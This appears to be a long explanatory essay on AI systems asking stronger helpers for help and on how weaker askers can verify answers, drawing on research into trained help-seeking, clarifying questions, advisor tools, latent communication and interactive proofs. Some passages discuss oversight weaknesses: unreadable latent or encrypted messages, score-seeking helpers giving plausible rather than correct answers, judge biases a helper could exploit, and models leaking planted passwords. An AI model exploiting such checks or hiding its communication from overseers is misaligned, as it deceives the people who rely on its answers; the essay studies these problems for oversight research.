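Untrained models asked at the wrong times. They didn't call the helper more often on harder problems, and frequently called it less. On the problems where they did call it, they often did worse than when they worked alone. Many of their questions were impossible to answer as written. In one problem, someone bought a $2 pen and some paper, and the model had to work out the change from $10. It asked the helper, "What is the cost of the pen?" The price was already in the problem, and the helper had no way of knowing it. Another model asked for the sum of a class's test scores without giving the scores.

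Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to get better at asking a 35-billion-parameter model for help. Teaching it when to ask and what to ask at the same time is awkward, because if the question was bad, nobody can tell whether the call was worthwhile. So they split the training into three stages.

1. Whether to ask. The small model tries each training problem 16 times alone. If it succeeds 12 times or fewer, the researchers mark the problem as one that needs help. The model then earns a reward for calling the helper on marked problems and for not calling it on the others.

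2. What to ask. A separate copy of the small model, called Qmaker, reads the problem and the reasoning so far. It writes the question, plus an instruction about how long or detailed the reply should be. Its reward is

   R = (question makes sense by itself) × (reply fits the budget) × (final answer is correct)

   where each factor is 1 or 0, so a single failure loses everything. A judge model decides whether the question makes sense by itself.

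3. How to use the reply. The first model practises the whole procedure with Qmaker writing its questions. Up to the call, it earns its reward mainly for deciding correctly whether to ask, and a correct final answer counts only a fifth as much. After the call, only the final answer counts. If correct answers were all that mattered throughout, the model might learn to ask every time.

After training, the model asked for help on about 20 percent of problems in MATH500, a fairly easy test for it, and 85 percent in AIME, a much harder competition. It also tended to ask earlier on harder mathematics problems, although nobody had trained it to. On programming problems it usually wrote a solution before asking, perhaps because it could suspect a mistake more easily than avoid one.

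At low and moderate budgets, this approach generally got more correct answers for the same cost than systems that send whole problems to the strong model or switch between models at each step. On AMC23, another mathematics competition, it sometimes beat an ideal system that knew in advance which of the two models would do better on each problem. That system had to give each problem entirely to one model, whereas the trained model could solve most of a problem itself and ask about the part it found hard.

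On one programming test, the small model alone solved 10.0 percent of the problems, and the helper alone solved 40.4 percent at a cost of 31,497 per attempt. The trained model with the helper solved 34.8 percent at a cost of 5,059, or about four fifths of the improvement for a sixth of the cost. The researchers had planted fake passwords in most of the problems to see whether the questions would reveal them, and 5.6 percent of attempts did. When training also took away Qmaker's reward for any attempt that revealed a password, the figure fell to 0.1 percent and accuracy hardly changed.

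Qmaker tended to ask about a narrow subproblem when the reply had to be short, and increasingly asked for help with the original task when the reply could be long. The last stage, learning to use the replies, mattered most in programming, where the small model still had to turn advice into working code. In mathematics, this stage barely changed accuracy, but it cut the number of calls on easy problems by more than a third.

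The comparison favours this method partly because it measures cost in tokens. If every call costs the same regardless of length, some of the simpler systems do as well or better. Kim and colleagues also leave out the cost of running the small model and Qmaker, and they acknowledge that one short question may miss facts scattered through a long document. Their problems included everything needed to solve them, but a person's task usually doesn't, so the helper may have to ask questions of its own.

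### Clarifying questions from the helper

Most AI agents don't ask enough. Wen and colleagues found that research agents usually failed to notice that a question was incomplete. When they did, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed nothing. This doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm, since agents may notice only the worst gaps.

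Agents that do ask often ask about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On information-finding tasks, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked questions in 23 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12 percent. No other agent asked in more than 5 percent. Of the 609 questions the agents asked between them, only 24 percent were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53 percent were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were not about any requirement.

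Questions can make a large difference if the helper has to ask them and somebody can answer. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 programming tasks from jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The agent received an incomplete request and was told to clarify the important details. It could ask a simulated client as many questions as it needed, but then had to write the software without further help.

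| Model | No questions | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The figures are the share of tasks that passed every test. For GPT-5.6 Luna, asking questions closed about 62 percent of the gap between its pass rate with the incomplete request and its pass rate with the full requirements. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67 percent of tasks after asking. These results are probably near the upper end of what questions can achieve, because the simulated client knew every requirement and another model checked each reply for completeness before the agent saw it. Even so, the agents misunderstood between 3 and 6 percent of the hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

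More information can even make the result worse. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 ask up to three or ten questions about each of 189 small programming tasks and then write a clearer description. A model then translated this description into a specification in Lean, a language that lets a computer check exact statements. With GPT-5.6 as the translator, the share of correct specifications rose from 59.3 to 65.6 percent, whether the limit was three questions or ten. When Sonnet also translated, the share fell from 60.3 percent to 57.7 percent with three questions and 56.1 percent with ten.

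Most of these differences could be due to chance, but Sonnet's losses have a plausible explanation. After the questions, fewer of its specifications were valid Lean, but a larger share of the valid ones were correct. The answers seem to have given Sonnet a better understanding of the task, but also more detail than it could reliably express. Most of the problems were in the conditions that describe a correct output.

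Simply telling a model to ask when it needs to doesn't work very well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that such models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to bring out what was missing. They trained models with a reward for each question that measures how much the user's reply helps:

log P(right answer | request and reply) − log P(right answer | request)

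P is the probability that a separate, unchanging model gives to the right answer. A question about something the user has already said gets almost no reward, because the reply hardly changes P. The model that asks the questions is also rewarded for asking when a request is ambiguous and answering directly when it isn't.

The councillor can tell the helper to list the facts it needs before it starts, and can also add anything about the city that the helper is unlikely to ask about. The councillor should be willing to answer "I don't know". In *PersonaCUABench*, 9 percent of the simulated users' replies contradicted the original task. Attempts with such a reply scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for other attempts in which the agent asked a question.

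## Passing the context instead of describing it

Summarising two hundred pages of transit plans would take the councillor's whole fifteen minutes, but attaching them to a question takes a few seconds. An asker who doesn't know which facts the helper needs may have to send all of them, which is mainly a burden if somebody has to type them. When the material already exists as text, the asker can copy it and leave the helper to find what matters.

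An asker can forward all the context, or give the helper a name for the material so the helper can look things up in it. Two language models can also work together without putting a question into words.

### Forwarding the whole conversation

Anthropic sells a tool that takes forwarding about as far as it can go. A cheap model does the whole task, which includes reading files, running commands and writing the final answer. When it gets stuck, or is about to commit itself to a plan, it can consult a stronger model, the advisor. Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the manual for developers, describes what happens in a call:

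1. The cheap model sends a call with nothing in it. If it does put a question in the call, the advisor never sees it.
2. Anthropic's server puts the brief together. It copies the developer's instructions, the descriptions of the tools, every earlier message and tool result, and whatever the cheap model has written so far in its current turn.
3. The advisor reads the copy and writes its advice. It can't use tools, and the server removes its private reasoning before passing the advice on.
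4. The cheap model carries on with the advice in front of it.

Here the cheap model only has to choose when to ask, whereas the small model that Kim and colleagues trained also had to learn what to ask. The cheap model can still raise a particular point by writing it in its ordinary text just before the call, because the server copies that text too. Anthropic suggests doing this in a new call when the model has found evidence against earlier advice.

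The advice usually takes 400 to 700 tokens, or 1,400 to 1,800 with the advisor's reasoning. On hard reasoning problems, advisors averaged between 4,200 and 5,900 tokens until Anthropic set a limit of 2,048. The average then fell to between 630 and 840 with no visible loss of quality, though Anthropic ran only 40 trials of each setting.

Passing the context means the cheap model doesn't have to write a brief, but the advisor has much more to read. Martin (2026) explains in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* that a model has to turn text into an internal working state before it can reply, and that this is the compute-heavy part of handling input. A provider can save that state and reuse it when the same text comes up again, but only for the same model, so the advisor can't reuse the cheap model's processing.

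This adds up when calls are frequent. Suppose the cheap model asks for advice after every 20,000 tokens, ten times in all. Its transcript ends up 200,000 tokens long, but the advisor has read

20,000 + 40,000 + … + 200,000 = 1,100,000 tokens

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the advisor processes the full transcript afresh at every call. Developers who use the advisor tool directly can save its state between calls, so that it processes only the latest 20,000 tokens afresh each time. Saving the state costs extra, but it pays for itself from about the third call in a conversation.

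### What the advisor adds

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), which announced the tool in April, gives results for two cheap models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems in nine languages, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 percentage points higher with Opus 4.6 advising it, and each task cost 11.9 percent less. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7 percent alone and 41.2 percent with Opus 4.6. The pair cost more than Haiku alone, but it cost 85 percent less than Sonnet alone and scored lower.

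Sonnet cost less to run with an advisor than alone, even though the advisor is an expensive model. In the podcast episode *The Open-Weight 2.8-Trillion Parameter Competing at the Frontier*, Krohn attributes this to a good early plan preventing failed attempts. That is plausible, but the two runs also differed in other ways. According to Anthropic's footnotes, Sonnet could reason before acting only when it worked alone, and it got Anthropic's special programming instructions only when it had an advisor. Turning off reasoning saves tokens, which could account for some or all of the lower cost, and the instructions could account for part of the gain.

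The Haiku comparison is cleaner because neither run used reasoning or the special instructions. The gain of 21.5 points on 1,266 questions is far too large to be luck, but an advisor might help less if Haiku were allowed to reason.

Krohn also reports later figures from Anthropic for SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming test. Sonnet 5 alone passed about 75 percent of 482 tasks, at 75 cents per task. When it consulted the stronger Fable 5 about once per task, it passed 84 percent, at $1.40 per task. Fable 5 alone passed 92 percent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* puts the pair's cost at 63 percent of Fable 5's, so Fable 5 must have cost about $2.22 per task. Adding the advisor therefore costs roughly $7 for each extra task solved, and switching from the pair to Fable 5 alone costs roughly $10 for each additional task solved. Fable 5 alone is the better choice when a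 failed task loses more than about $10, which is close to what Goedecke recommends.

Anthropic's manual states that the benefit shrinks as the cheap model's ability approaches the advisor's. An equally able advisor reading the same transcript would often reach the same conclusions. The published scores fit the claim but are weak evidence for it, because Haiku's large gain and Sonnet's small one come from different tests. Anthropic also tried reminding models that they hadn't yet consulted the advisor, which raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about seven points, made no measurable difference to Sonnet's and slightly lowered Opus's. However, Opus may have gained nothing because it already calls the advisor about as often as it should.

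A reminder can also come too early. On tasks where models normally made their first call on the seventh turn or later, reminding them before the second turn was associated with a drop of three to four points. At that stage the transcript may contain little more than the task, so forwarding it adds little context, and the early call may replace a better one later. Anthropic recommends that the model look at a few files first, call before it starts any real work, and on difficult tasks call again once it has test results.

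Even a well-timed call can't give the advisor facts that nobody has written down. If the depot never came up in the conversation, an advisor without tools has no way to get that information. Forwarding the transcript also shares everything else in it, including any passwords and private remarks.

The helper may also do worse when given material it doesn't need, as the helpers in AOrchestra did. But those helpers were doing one piece of a task, while an advisor has to judge the work as a whole. The failed attempts are probably some of the most useful things it can read.

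### Giving a large object a name

Forwarding stops working when the material doesn't fit in the helper's context window. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million elements, which is too long to show even to the first person in a tree of fifteen-minute workers. The taxonomy, which mostly reviews Christiano's work, solves this with pointers, which are short names for large objects that people can pass on without reading the objects themselves.

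In the earlier multiplication example, a worker could mark the numbers 300 and 5019 as separate objects. The next worker would then see only "What is #1 * #2?" They could open #2 and find 5019, or leave both closed and ask someone else whether #1 equals 1. A book can be passed the same way. Opening #1 shows the first sentence and a pointer to the rest. Opening that pointer shows the second sentence and another pointer, and so on.

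Ought doesn't let workers change the object behind a pointer. If they could, one worker's change might affect a distant part of the tree, and it would be harder to define what each worker should do. As it is, their job is to return whatever is most helpful to the person who asked.

A pointer can also stand for a conversation. Someone who has asked for the size of an American football field can send "What about a soccer field?" to the same conversation without repeating what they want to know. A pointer can also stand for the tree of questions that led to the current one. A worker who doesn't know which unit to answer in can have someone look through that tree instead of asking a clarifying question. Ought expects this kind of reasoning to be difficult in a large tree, because nobody can see more than a small part of it.

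The councillor might want to know what the city spent on replacing rails in 2019. The city's archive holds thirty years of maintenance accounts, with a 5,000-word report for every month, or 1.8 million words in total. The brief would consist of the councillor's question and the pointer #1.

1. The helper opens #1 and sees thirty pointers, one for each year.
2. It opens the pointer for 2019 and sees twelve more, one for each month.
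3. It runs a search for "rail replacement" in those twelve reports, which returns eight passages of fifty words.
4. It reads the passages and adds up the amounts.

The helper has read 42 labels and 400 words. But if the March report uses the term "track renewal" for the work, the search will miss it. The total will be too low, with no sign of the error in the answer.

A more careful helper could give each of the twelve reports to a separate assistant and ask how much the city spent on replacing rails, under whatever name that spending appears. The assistants would read 60,000 words between them, but none would read more than 5,000, and the helper would only have to add up twelve numbers. To answer a question about how the condition of the track had changed over thirty years, somebody might still have to read all 360 reports. Pointers save the asker from describing the archive, but somebody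 still has to decide where to look, and mistakes now happen at that step.

Language models can do this by writing code. In 2025, Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab proposed Recursive Language Models, which store a long text as a variable in a programming environment instead of putting all of it in the main model's context window. The model gets the question and writes short programs that print a passage, search for a phrase or cut the text into pieces. It can also call a model on any of the pieces and store the answer in another variable. The search of the 2019 accounts and the twelve assistants would each take a few lines of code. Programming assistants work similarly when they list the files in a folder and search them instead of reading everything.

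Ought points out that workers who can ask each other questions and pass pointers could in principle carry out any computation. Each could perform a single step of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, while seeing only one cell of its tape. But Yudkowsky's objection still applies, because none of them needs to understand the program.

### Letting the helper write the next few words

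If both parties are models, the asker can have the helper write part of the solution instead of asking it a question. *RelayLLM* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to write a special command containing a number, such as 20, when it reaches a difficult step. The large model receives the problem and the solution so far, without the command, and writes the next 20 tokens. The small model continues from there.

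Huang and colleagues taught the small model the command by inserting it at random points in the model's own writing. They then had the model make several attempts at each problem and rewarded it according to how much help the problem seemed to need.

- If at least one unaided attempt succeeded, every unaided success earned 1.5. A success with help earned 1 minus the share of tokens that the large model wrote.
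- If only attempts with help succeeded, not asking for help cost a point.
- If every attempt failed, the model earned a small reward for having asked.

Without the extra reward for working alone, the large model wrote 4.10 percent of the tokens instead of 1.07 percent, and accuracy did not improve.

The small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 42.5 percent on six mathematics tests before training. After training, it averaged 49.5 percent with an eight-billion-parameter helper, which scored 54.1 percent alone. Some of the gain came from the training, because the trained model averages about 44 percent without the helper. Help at test time therefore adds about five points, even though the small model gets it for only one token in a hundred.

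But that share includes only the tokens the large model writes. At every call, the large model must also read the problem and the whole solution so far, so part of the computation has again moved into reading. The small model also adapts to a particular helper. When Huang and colleagues replaced the helper with a larger model of 14 billion parameters, accuracy fell slightly.

### Sending internal states

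When a model reads, it computes a long list of numbers for each token and uses them to decide what to write. Written advice conveys only part of what these numbers contain, and it takes the stronger model time to write. Several groups have therefore tried sending the numbers directly from a strong model to a weak one.

In *Latent Bridge* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the large model reads the problem but writes nothing. Reading is much faster than writing because a model can read all the tokens at once but has to write them one after another. A trained converter, the bridge, translates the large model's numbers into a form the small model can use, and the small model writes the entire answer. For a problem of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 10,000, Wang and colleagues estimate that the large model does an eleventh of the computing it would do if it wrote the answer itself.

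A four-billion-parameter model improved from 63.9 to about 67 percent on math and programming tests when Qwen3.8-Max read for it, and to 68.0 percent when the large model also read the unfinished answer from time to time. Answers took 120 seconds on average instead of 132 because the small model wrote less. Training the small model on the same kind of material without a helper raised its score only to 64.2 percent, so training alone doesn't explain the gain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that to show their method is better than written advice, they would need to compare the two using the same amount of computing.

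They also don't show that the small model uses what the large one worked out about the particular problem. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, checked this for two earlier methods by swapping each message for one that the helper had produced for an unrelated question. They then compared two quantities:

total gain = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with no message

gain from content = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with an unrelated message

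In one case the total gain was 15.44 points, but only 0.42 points came from content. The gain from content was at most 0.60 points in all five comparisons. The small model improved because the connection was trained, and the helper's information about the question made almost no difference. This also explains why using a better helper added little. With one of the methods, the strongest helper scored almost 30 points more than the weakest when working alone, but replacing the weakest with the strongest raised the small model's score by only 3.5 points.

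Wu and colleagues' own system does much better on this check. Its helper drafts an answer and sends the internal numbers from the draft. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a model with half a billion parameters scored 37.5 percent alone, 78.0 percent with messages from an eight-billion-parameter helper, and 36.4 percent with messages meant for other questions. The small model usually scored higher with the internal numbers than with the same draft as text, by 5.85 points on average.

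However, the helper has already chosen an answer by then, so the small model may mostly be repeating it. The method also loses the saving that Wang and colleagues wanted, because the helper has to write a draft. But when the two models know different facts, the pair can do better than either model alone.

### What a person can still read

A colleague of the councillor can read a written brief and notice that the question leaves out the depot. Anthropic's calls to the advisor are empty, so there is no question to check, although the transcript shows what information the advisor had. When the advisor is the newest Opus model, its advice reaches the developer encrypted, so the cheap model can use it but the developer can't read it. A developer who wants to see the advice can choose the older Opus 4.8. In RelayLLM, anyone with access to the system can see which words the large model wrote but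 has to guess what the small model was stuck on. When models pass internal states, the help itself is a set of numbers that nobody can read directly.

Losing readable questions is serious if the purpose of dividing the work is to let people oversee it, as it was for Ought. Readable questions also have everyday uses. Kim and colleagues could count how often their model revealed planted passwords because its questions were ordinary text.

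Wu and colleagues' training suggests a partial remedy. Before teaching the small model to use the helper's numbers, they taught it to write out a text from the numbers alone, and they kept repeating this exercise so that it wouldn't lose the ability. Someone could inspect a message by having the small model write it out this way. But Wu and colleagues used the exercise to make the messages usable, not to oversee them, and a fluent transcript could still omit something that changed the answer. Swapping in an unrelated message shows whether the original affected the answer, but not what it contained.

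## Checking an answer the asker could not have found

Two minutes after the councillor sends the maintenance question, the AI returns a low, middle and high figure for each design, with a source for every number. The councillor couldn't have worked any of this out and has perhaps five minutes to decide whether to use it.

The problem is worse if, as Ought assumes, the helper cares only about its score. The results of a decision may take years to appear, and a helper that can get full marks for a plausible answer has no reason to look for the right one.

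Ought calls a task closed if anyone can easily see whether the helper has succeeded, and open-ended if deciding what counts as success is part of the work. Persuading Bob to buy a book is closed, because it's easy to check whether he bought it. Finding a book that will help Bob is open-ended, because the right book depends on what he needs help with and how he likes to be helped. Someone who can only measure sales may reward the helper for selling Bob a useless book.

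### From a direct test to no test at all

Many tasks fall somewhere between the sale and the helpful book, depending on what kind of check is available.

| Way of checking | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct test | Run a timetabling program on last year's journeys | It fails on journeys nobody tested |
| Certificate | Have a computer check a mathematical proof | The proof is of the wrong statement |
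| Sampling | Look up 30 of the 1,000 figures in a report | The one serious error is elsewhere |
| Reputation | Hire a firm whose past estimates were accurate | This job is different from the past ones |
| None in time | Ask which design the city will prefer in thirty years | Anything |

A certificate is extra material that makes an answer easy to check. Suppose a helper says that a timetable can run with twelve trams but not with eleven. The helper's schedule shows that twelve are enough. To show that eleven aren't, the helper only has to point out that the timetable has twelve trams on the road at 8:15. Finding the schedule may have taken a long search, but the asker can check both claims in a few minutes.

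Computer-checked proofs are an extreme case. Anthropic reports that its model Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days to write a complete proof of Fermat's last theorem in Lean. The computer checks every step, so a reader mainly has to confirm that the very short statement at the top is Fermat's last theorem.

Checking a random sample usually catches common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If a tenth of the 1,000 figures are wrong, a random sample of 30 has about a 4 percent chance (0.9³⁰) of containing no errors. If only ten figures are wrong, that chance rises to about 74 percent, so the check would probably miss all ten, even if one were an important figure such as the price of a tram.

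Reputation lets the asker rely on checks that other people have made. It is less useful for an AI whose record comes from closed tasks, because that record doesn't show how well the AI does when nobody can check its answers.

### Checking a product without computing it

In 1977, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how much cheaper a check can be than the work itself. His example was multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two grids with n rows and n columns in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. Suppose a helper has done this for grids A and B and says that the product is C. The asker can check it as follows:

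1. Toss a coin n times to make a random list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two results differ.

Multiplying a grid by a list takes n² multiplications, so a round takes about 3n². For n = 1,000, this is three million multiplications instead of a billion.

Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the helper writes 51 instead of 50. There are four possible lists:

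| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

A wrong answer never has more than an even chance of passing. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that isn't zero, say d in row i and column j. Keep every coin toss except the j-th fixed. The i-th number in Dr is then a constant plus d times the j-th toss, so it changes when that toss changes from 0 to 1. It can be zero for at most one of the two, and C passes only if it is zero. With a fresh list each time,

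P(a wrong C passes k rounds) ≤ (1/2)ᵏ

Twenty rounds reduce the chance of accepting a wrong answer to less than one in a million, and take 6 percent of the work of multiplying the grids. This limit applies to every wrong answer, however cleverly the helper chose it, but only if the helper can't predict the coin tosses. A helper who knew that r would be (1, 0) could write anything in the second column without being caught.

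### Questioning a more powerful helper

An asker can become convinced of something they cannot see. Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a helper says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person holds the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A truthful helper can always tell, but if the balls are the same colour, the helper can only guess, and has less than a one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row.

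This is a simple interactive proof. In general, the verifier can toss coins, and its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The prover has unlimited computing power. If the claim is true, an honest prover must be able to convince the verifier with probability at least 2/3. If it is false, no prover may succeed with probability more than 1/3. Repeating the procedure makes both kinds of error as rare as the verifier likes.

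Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that verifiers can check exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE, a result usually written IP = PSPACE. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a fixed number of moves. The number of possible games may be enormous, but a verifier with time to examine only a few can still check the answer.

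The proof relies on an earlier method for checking enormous sums. Suppose the asker wants to add up the values of g(x, y) = 2xy + y for every case where x and y are each 0 or 1. The correct total is 4, but the helper says 5.

1. The asker wants to see how the total depends on x, so it asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a formula. The true formula is 2x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. To support the false total, the helper has to send something else, such as 3x + 1, whose values add up to 5.
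2. The asker picks a random x, say 10. The helper's formula gives 31, so the helper now has to defend the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 31. It is really 21.
3. The asker requests g(10, y) as a formula. The truth is 21y, but the values at 0 and 1 must now add up to 31, so the helper sends 21y + 5.
4. The asker picks a random y, say 7, for which the helper's formula gives 152. The asker works out g(10, 7) directly and gets 147, which exposes the lie.

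A helper that sends a false formula can escape detection only if the asker happens to pick a point where that formula agrees with the true one. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so this is very unlikely if the asker chooses from a large range. With 50 variables, the sum has more than a thousand trillion values, but the asker needs only 50 rounds and one calculation of its own to check it.

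In practice, even an honest prover may need an impossible amount of time. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum addressed this in *Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles* (2008). They describe a calculation as layers of additions and multiplications. The method for checking sums turns a claim about the final result into a claim about the layer below, and so on down to the input, which the asker already has. The prover needs only a moderate amount of time if the calculation itself does. The asker's time grows little faster than the length of the input, provided the calculation doesn't have too many layers. Someone could therefore pay a data centre to do such a calculation and check the result on a laptop.

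None of this helps with the maintenance estimate, because nobody can state exactly what makes it correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tries to bring such methods closer to cases like this by treating a person's questioning of a language model as an interactive proof. It allows another model to do the checking only if there is a limit on how often that model accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. This condition is demanding, since developers usually judge such checkers by their average performance, and models acting as judges tend to favour answers that are a certain length, appear in a certain position or were written by the judge itself. A helper could exploit any of these biases.

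### Help from a stranger with no shared language

Checking can also replace some of the work of explaining. Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, imagine that Bob, who has limited computing power, receives a radio signal from Alice, an all-powerful extraterrestrial. He wants her to solve a hard problem, but they have no language in common. (A more everyday version is a computer that has to work with an unfamiliar printer without a driver.)

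Bob goes through the possible programs for translating between himself and Alice. With each one, he tries to get her to prove an answer to him through an interactive proof. If the translation is wrong, Alice's replies will usually be nonsense and the proof will fail, so Bob tries the next program. A wrong translation is very unlikely to make him accept a wrong answer, because the proof protects him from misunderstandings the same way it protects him from lies.

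Juba and Sudan prove that Bob can solve every problem in PSPACE this way, as long as Alice is helpful. Alice is helpful if, whatever she and Bob have said to each other so far, someone with Bob's limits has some way to get the answers from her. Juba and Sudan also prove that Bob can't solve harder problems this way, even if Alice has no wish to deceive him. Whatever method he uses on such a problem, there is some Alice who would be helpful to somebody else but whom he misunderstands. For example, if Alice says "left" to mean "right", she and Bob could have a sensible conversation without noticing.

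Trying every translation is extremely slow. There are about a million possible programs of 20 bits and a trillion of 40 bits, and Juba and Sudan show that, under a standard assumption, no method avoids this exponential growth. The result is useful in practice because it identifies what communication without a common language requires. *Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2009) extends the idea to other goals and argues that such communication is possible if the two parties' goals are compatible and each can verify whether it has achieved its own.

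Someone who asks an AI for a program can do something similar on a small scale. If the program fails its tests, they can reword the request and try again without finding out what the AI misunderstood. The councillor can't do this with a question about the character of the city, because a reply to a slightly different question would look just as good.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Checking an answer is certainly easier than finding one for factoring and matrix products, and the same seems true of many practical achievements. Almost nobody could have planned a moon landing, but anyone with a television could see that the astronauts had arrived. People often hand over work they couldn't do themselves, which would be strange if they had no idea whether the result was any good.

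Wentworth thinks non-experts mostly get good work for a different reason, which is that the work is standardised. Placebos easily fool patients, but doctors have some idea of which treatments work and can tell, to some extent, when another doctor is doing badly, so patients benefit without checking anything themselves. When the work isn't standard, clients often do poorly. A relative of Wentworth's who works in the septic business hired someone to build a simple app for keeping track of customers, and it was slow and full of bugs.

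Critics replied that nobody needs to be a programmer to notice that an app is slow. Wentworth agrees, but the relative noticed only after paying for it, and still couldn't tell which developer would do better. So Wentworth is right that recognising a bad product isn't enough to get a good one. This matters less when a new attempt costs a few cents and takes two minutes, since the client can reject five versions in an afternoon. But that only removes the faults a client can see, and a client can't see from using an app that it stores customers' details insecurely.

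*Can You Judge without Doing?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, similarly distinguishes quality that is visible in the finished product from quality that also depends on how the work was done, which the product doesn't show. Film critics can judge camera work without operating a camera, and wine critics can rate wines they couldn't make, because the quality is in the product. The paper suggests that people learn to judge visible quality by practising on simulated examples, and that they use a record of the process to judge hidden quality. If neither is possible, it suggests doing a modest amount of the work themselves to keep their judgement accurate.

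The maintenance estimate is mostly of the second kind. A total of 80 million looks the same whether the AI read the tram accounts or made the number up. This is a good reason to ask for the source of every figure, as in the brief.

Factual questions pose another difficulty, because a person or model that doesn't know when a bridge opened can't check the date by reasoning, the way they could retrace a calculation. *The Future of Facts* (2026) argues that models are better at verifying facts than at producing them, but it also mentions an earlier test of one model that found no such advantage on a standard set of factual questions.

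### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought hoped to make hard answers checkable by splitting the check into easier ones, a method it calls factored evaluation. Someone who knows nothing about eye surgery can't tell whether one list of things to consider is better than another. But they can read the ten most relevant Reddit posts and reward an accurate answer about which factors those posts discuss. Several answers like this help them judge the longer list, which then helps them judge a recommendation about the surgery.

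Ought (2020) tested the idea in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An "expert", who had read a whole film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert built a case for the claim from smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The claim passed only if every step passed.

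Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and one of 25 false ones. This is encouraging, but Ought had picked the cut-off points after seeing the data. Two other settings were right 59 and 55 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for rejecting every claim.

Judges given the same evidence disagreed widely about the same step. Requiring every step to pass makes this problem worse. If judges wrongly reject each step of a true four-step argument one time in five, the argument passes only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). Ought made the rule strict on purpose because it cared most about not accepting false claims.

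The judges were also bad at noticing missing evidence. A judge who sees one step can find a bad step much more easily than a missing one. Ought examined nine false claims that passed under one of the settings, and in eight of them the judges had missed that part of the claim had no support. Other mistakes came from quotations that were misleading on their own. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review showed that they were older (one had finished college), but no short quotation made this clear.

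### How well weaker checkers do

Early results with people and language models were encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did without it, so they must have used some of its good answers without accepting all of its bad ones.

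Stronger helpers make mistakes that are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check each other's solutions to problems with known answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17 percent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, while strong ones are more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there.

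A better helper may therefore reduce the mistakes the asker accepts by less than the drop in its own mistakes would suggest. Suppose a weak helper gets 50 of 100 answers wrong and the checker catches 68 percent of those mistakes, so 16 get through. If a stronger helper gets only 15 wrong but the checker catches 17 percent of them, about 12 get through. The stronger helper makes 70 percent fewer mistakes, but the asker accepts only 22 percent fewer.

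A stronger model isn't always a better checker. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving were steadily better at checking, but on hard mathematics problems, checking accuracy levelled off at around 65 percent, where guessing would give 50. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the answers. In 39 percent of the cases where they wrongly rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, they had made a mistake in their own solution. A checker that works this way gains little from checking being easier than solving. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are better at both solving and checking, but a weak checker facing a strong helper is in much the same position.

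Explanations don't reliably help either. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) showed 19 students answers to competition mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6 percent of the answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 80.9 percent when they also saw the model's reasoning. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the lack of improvement is surprising.

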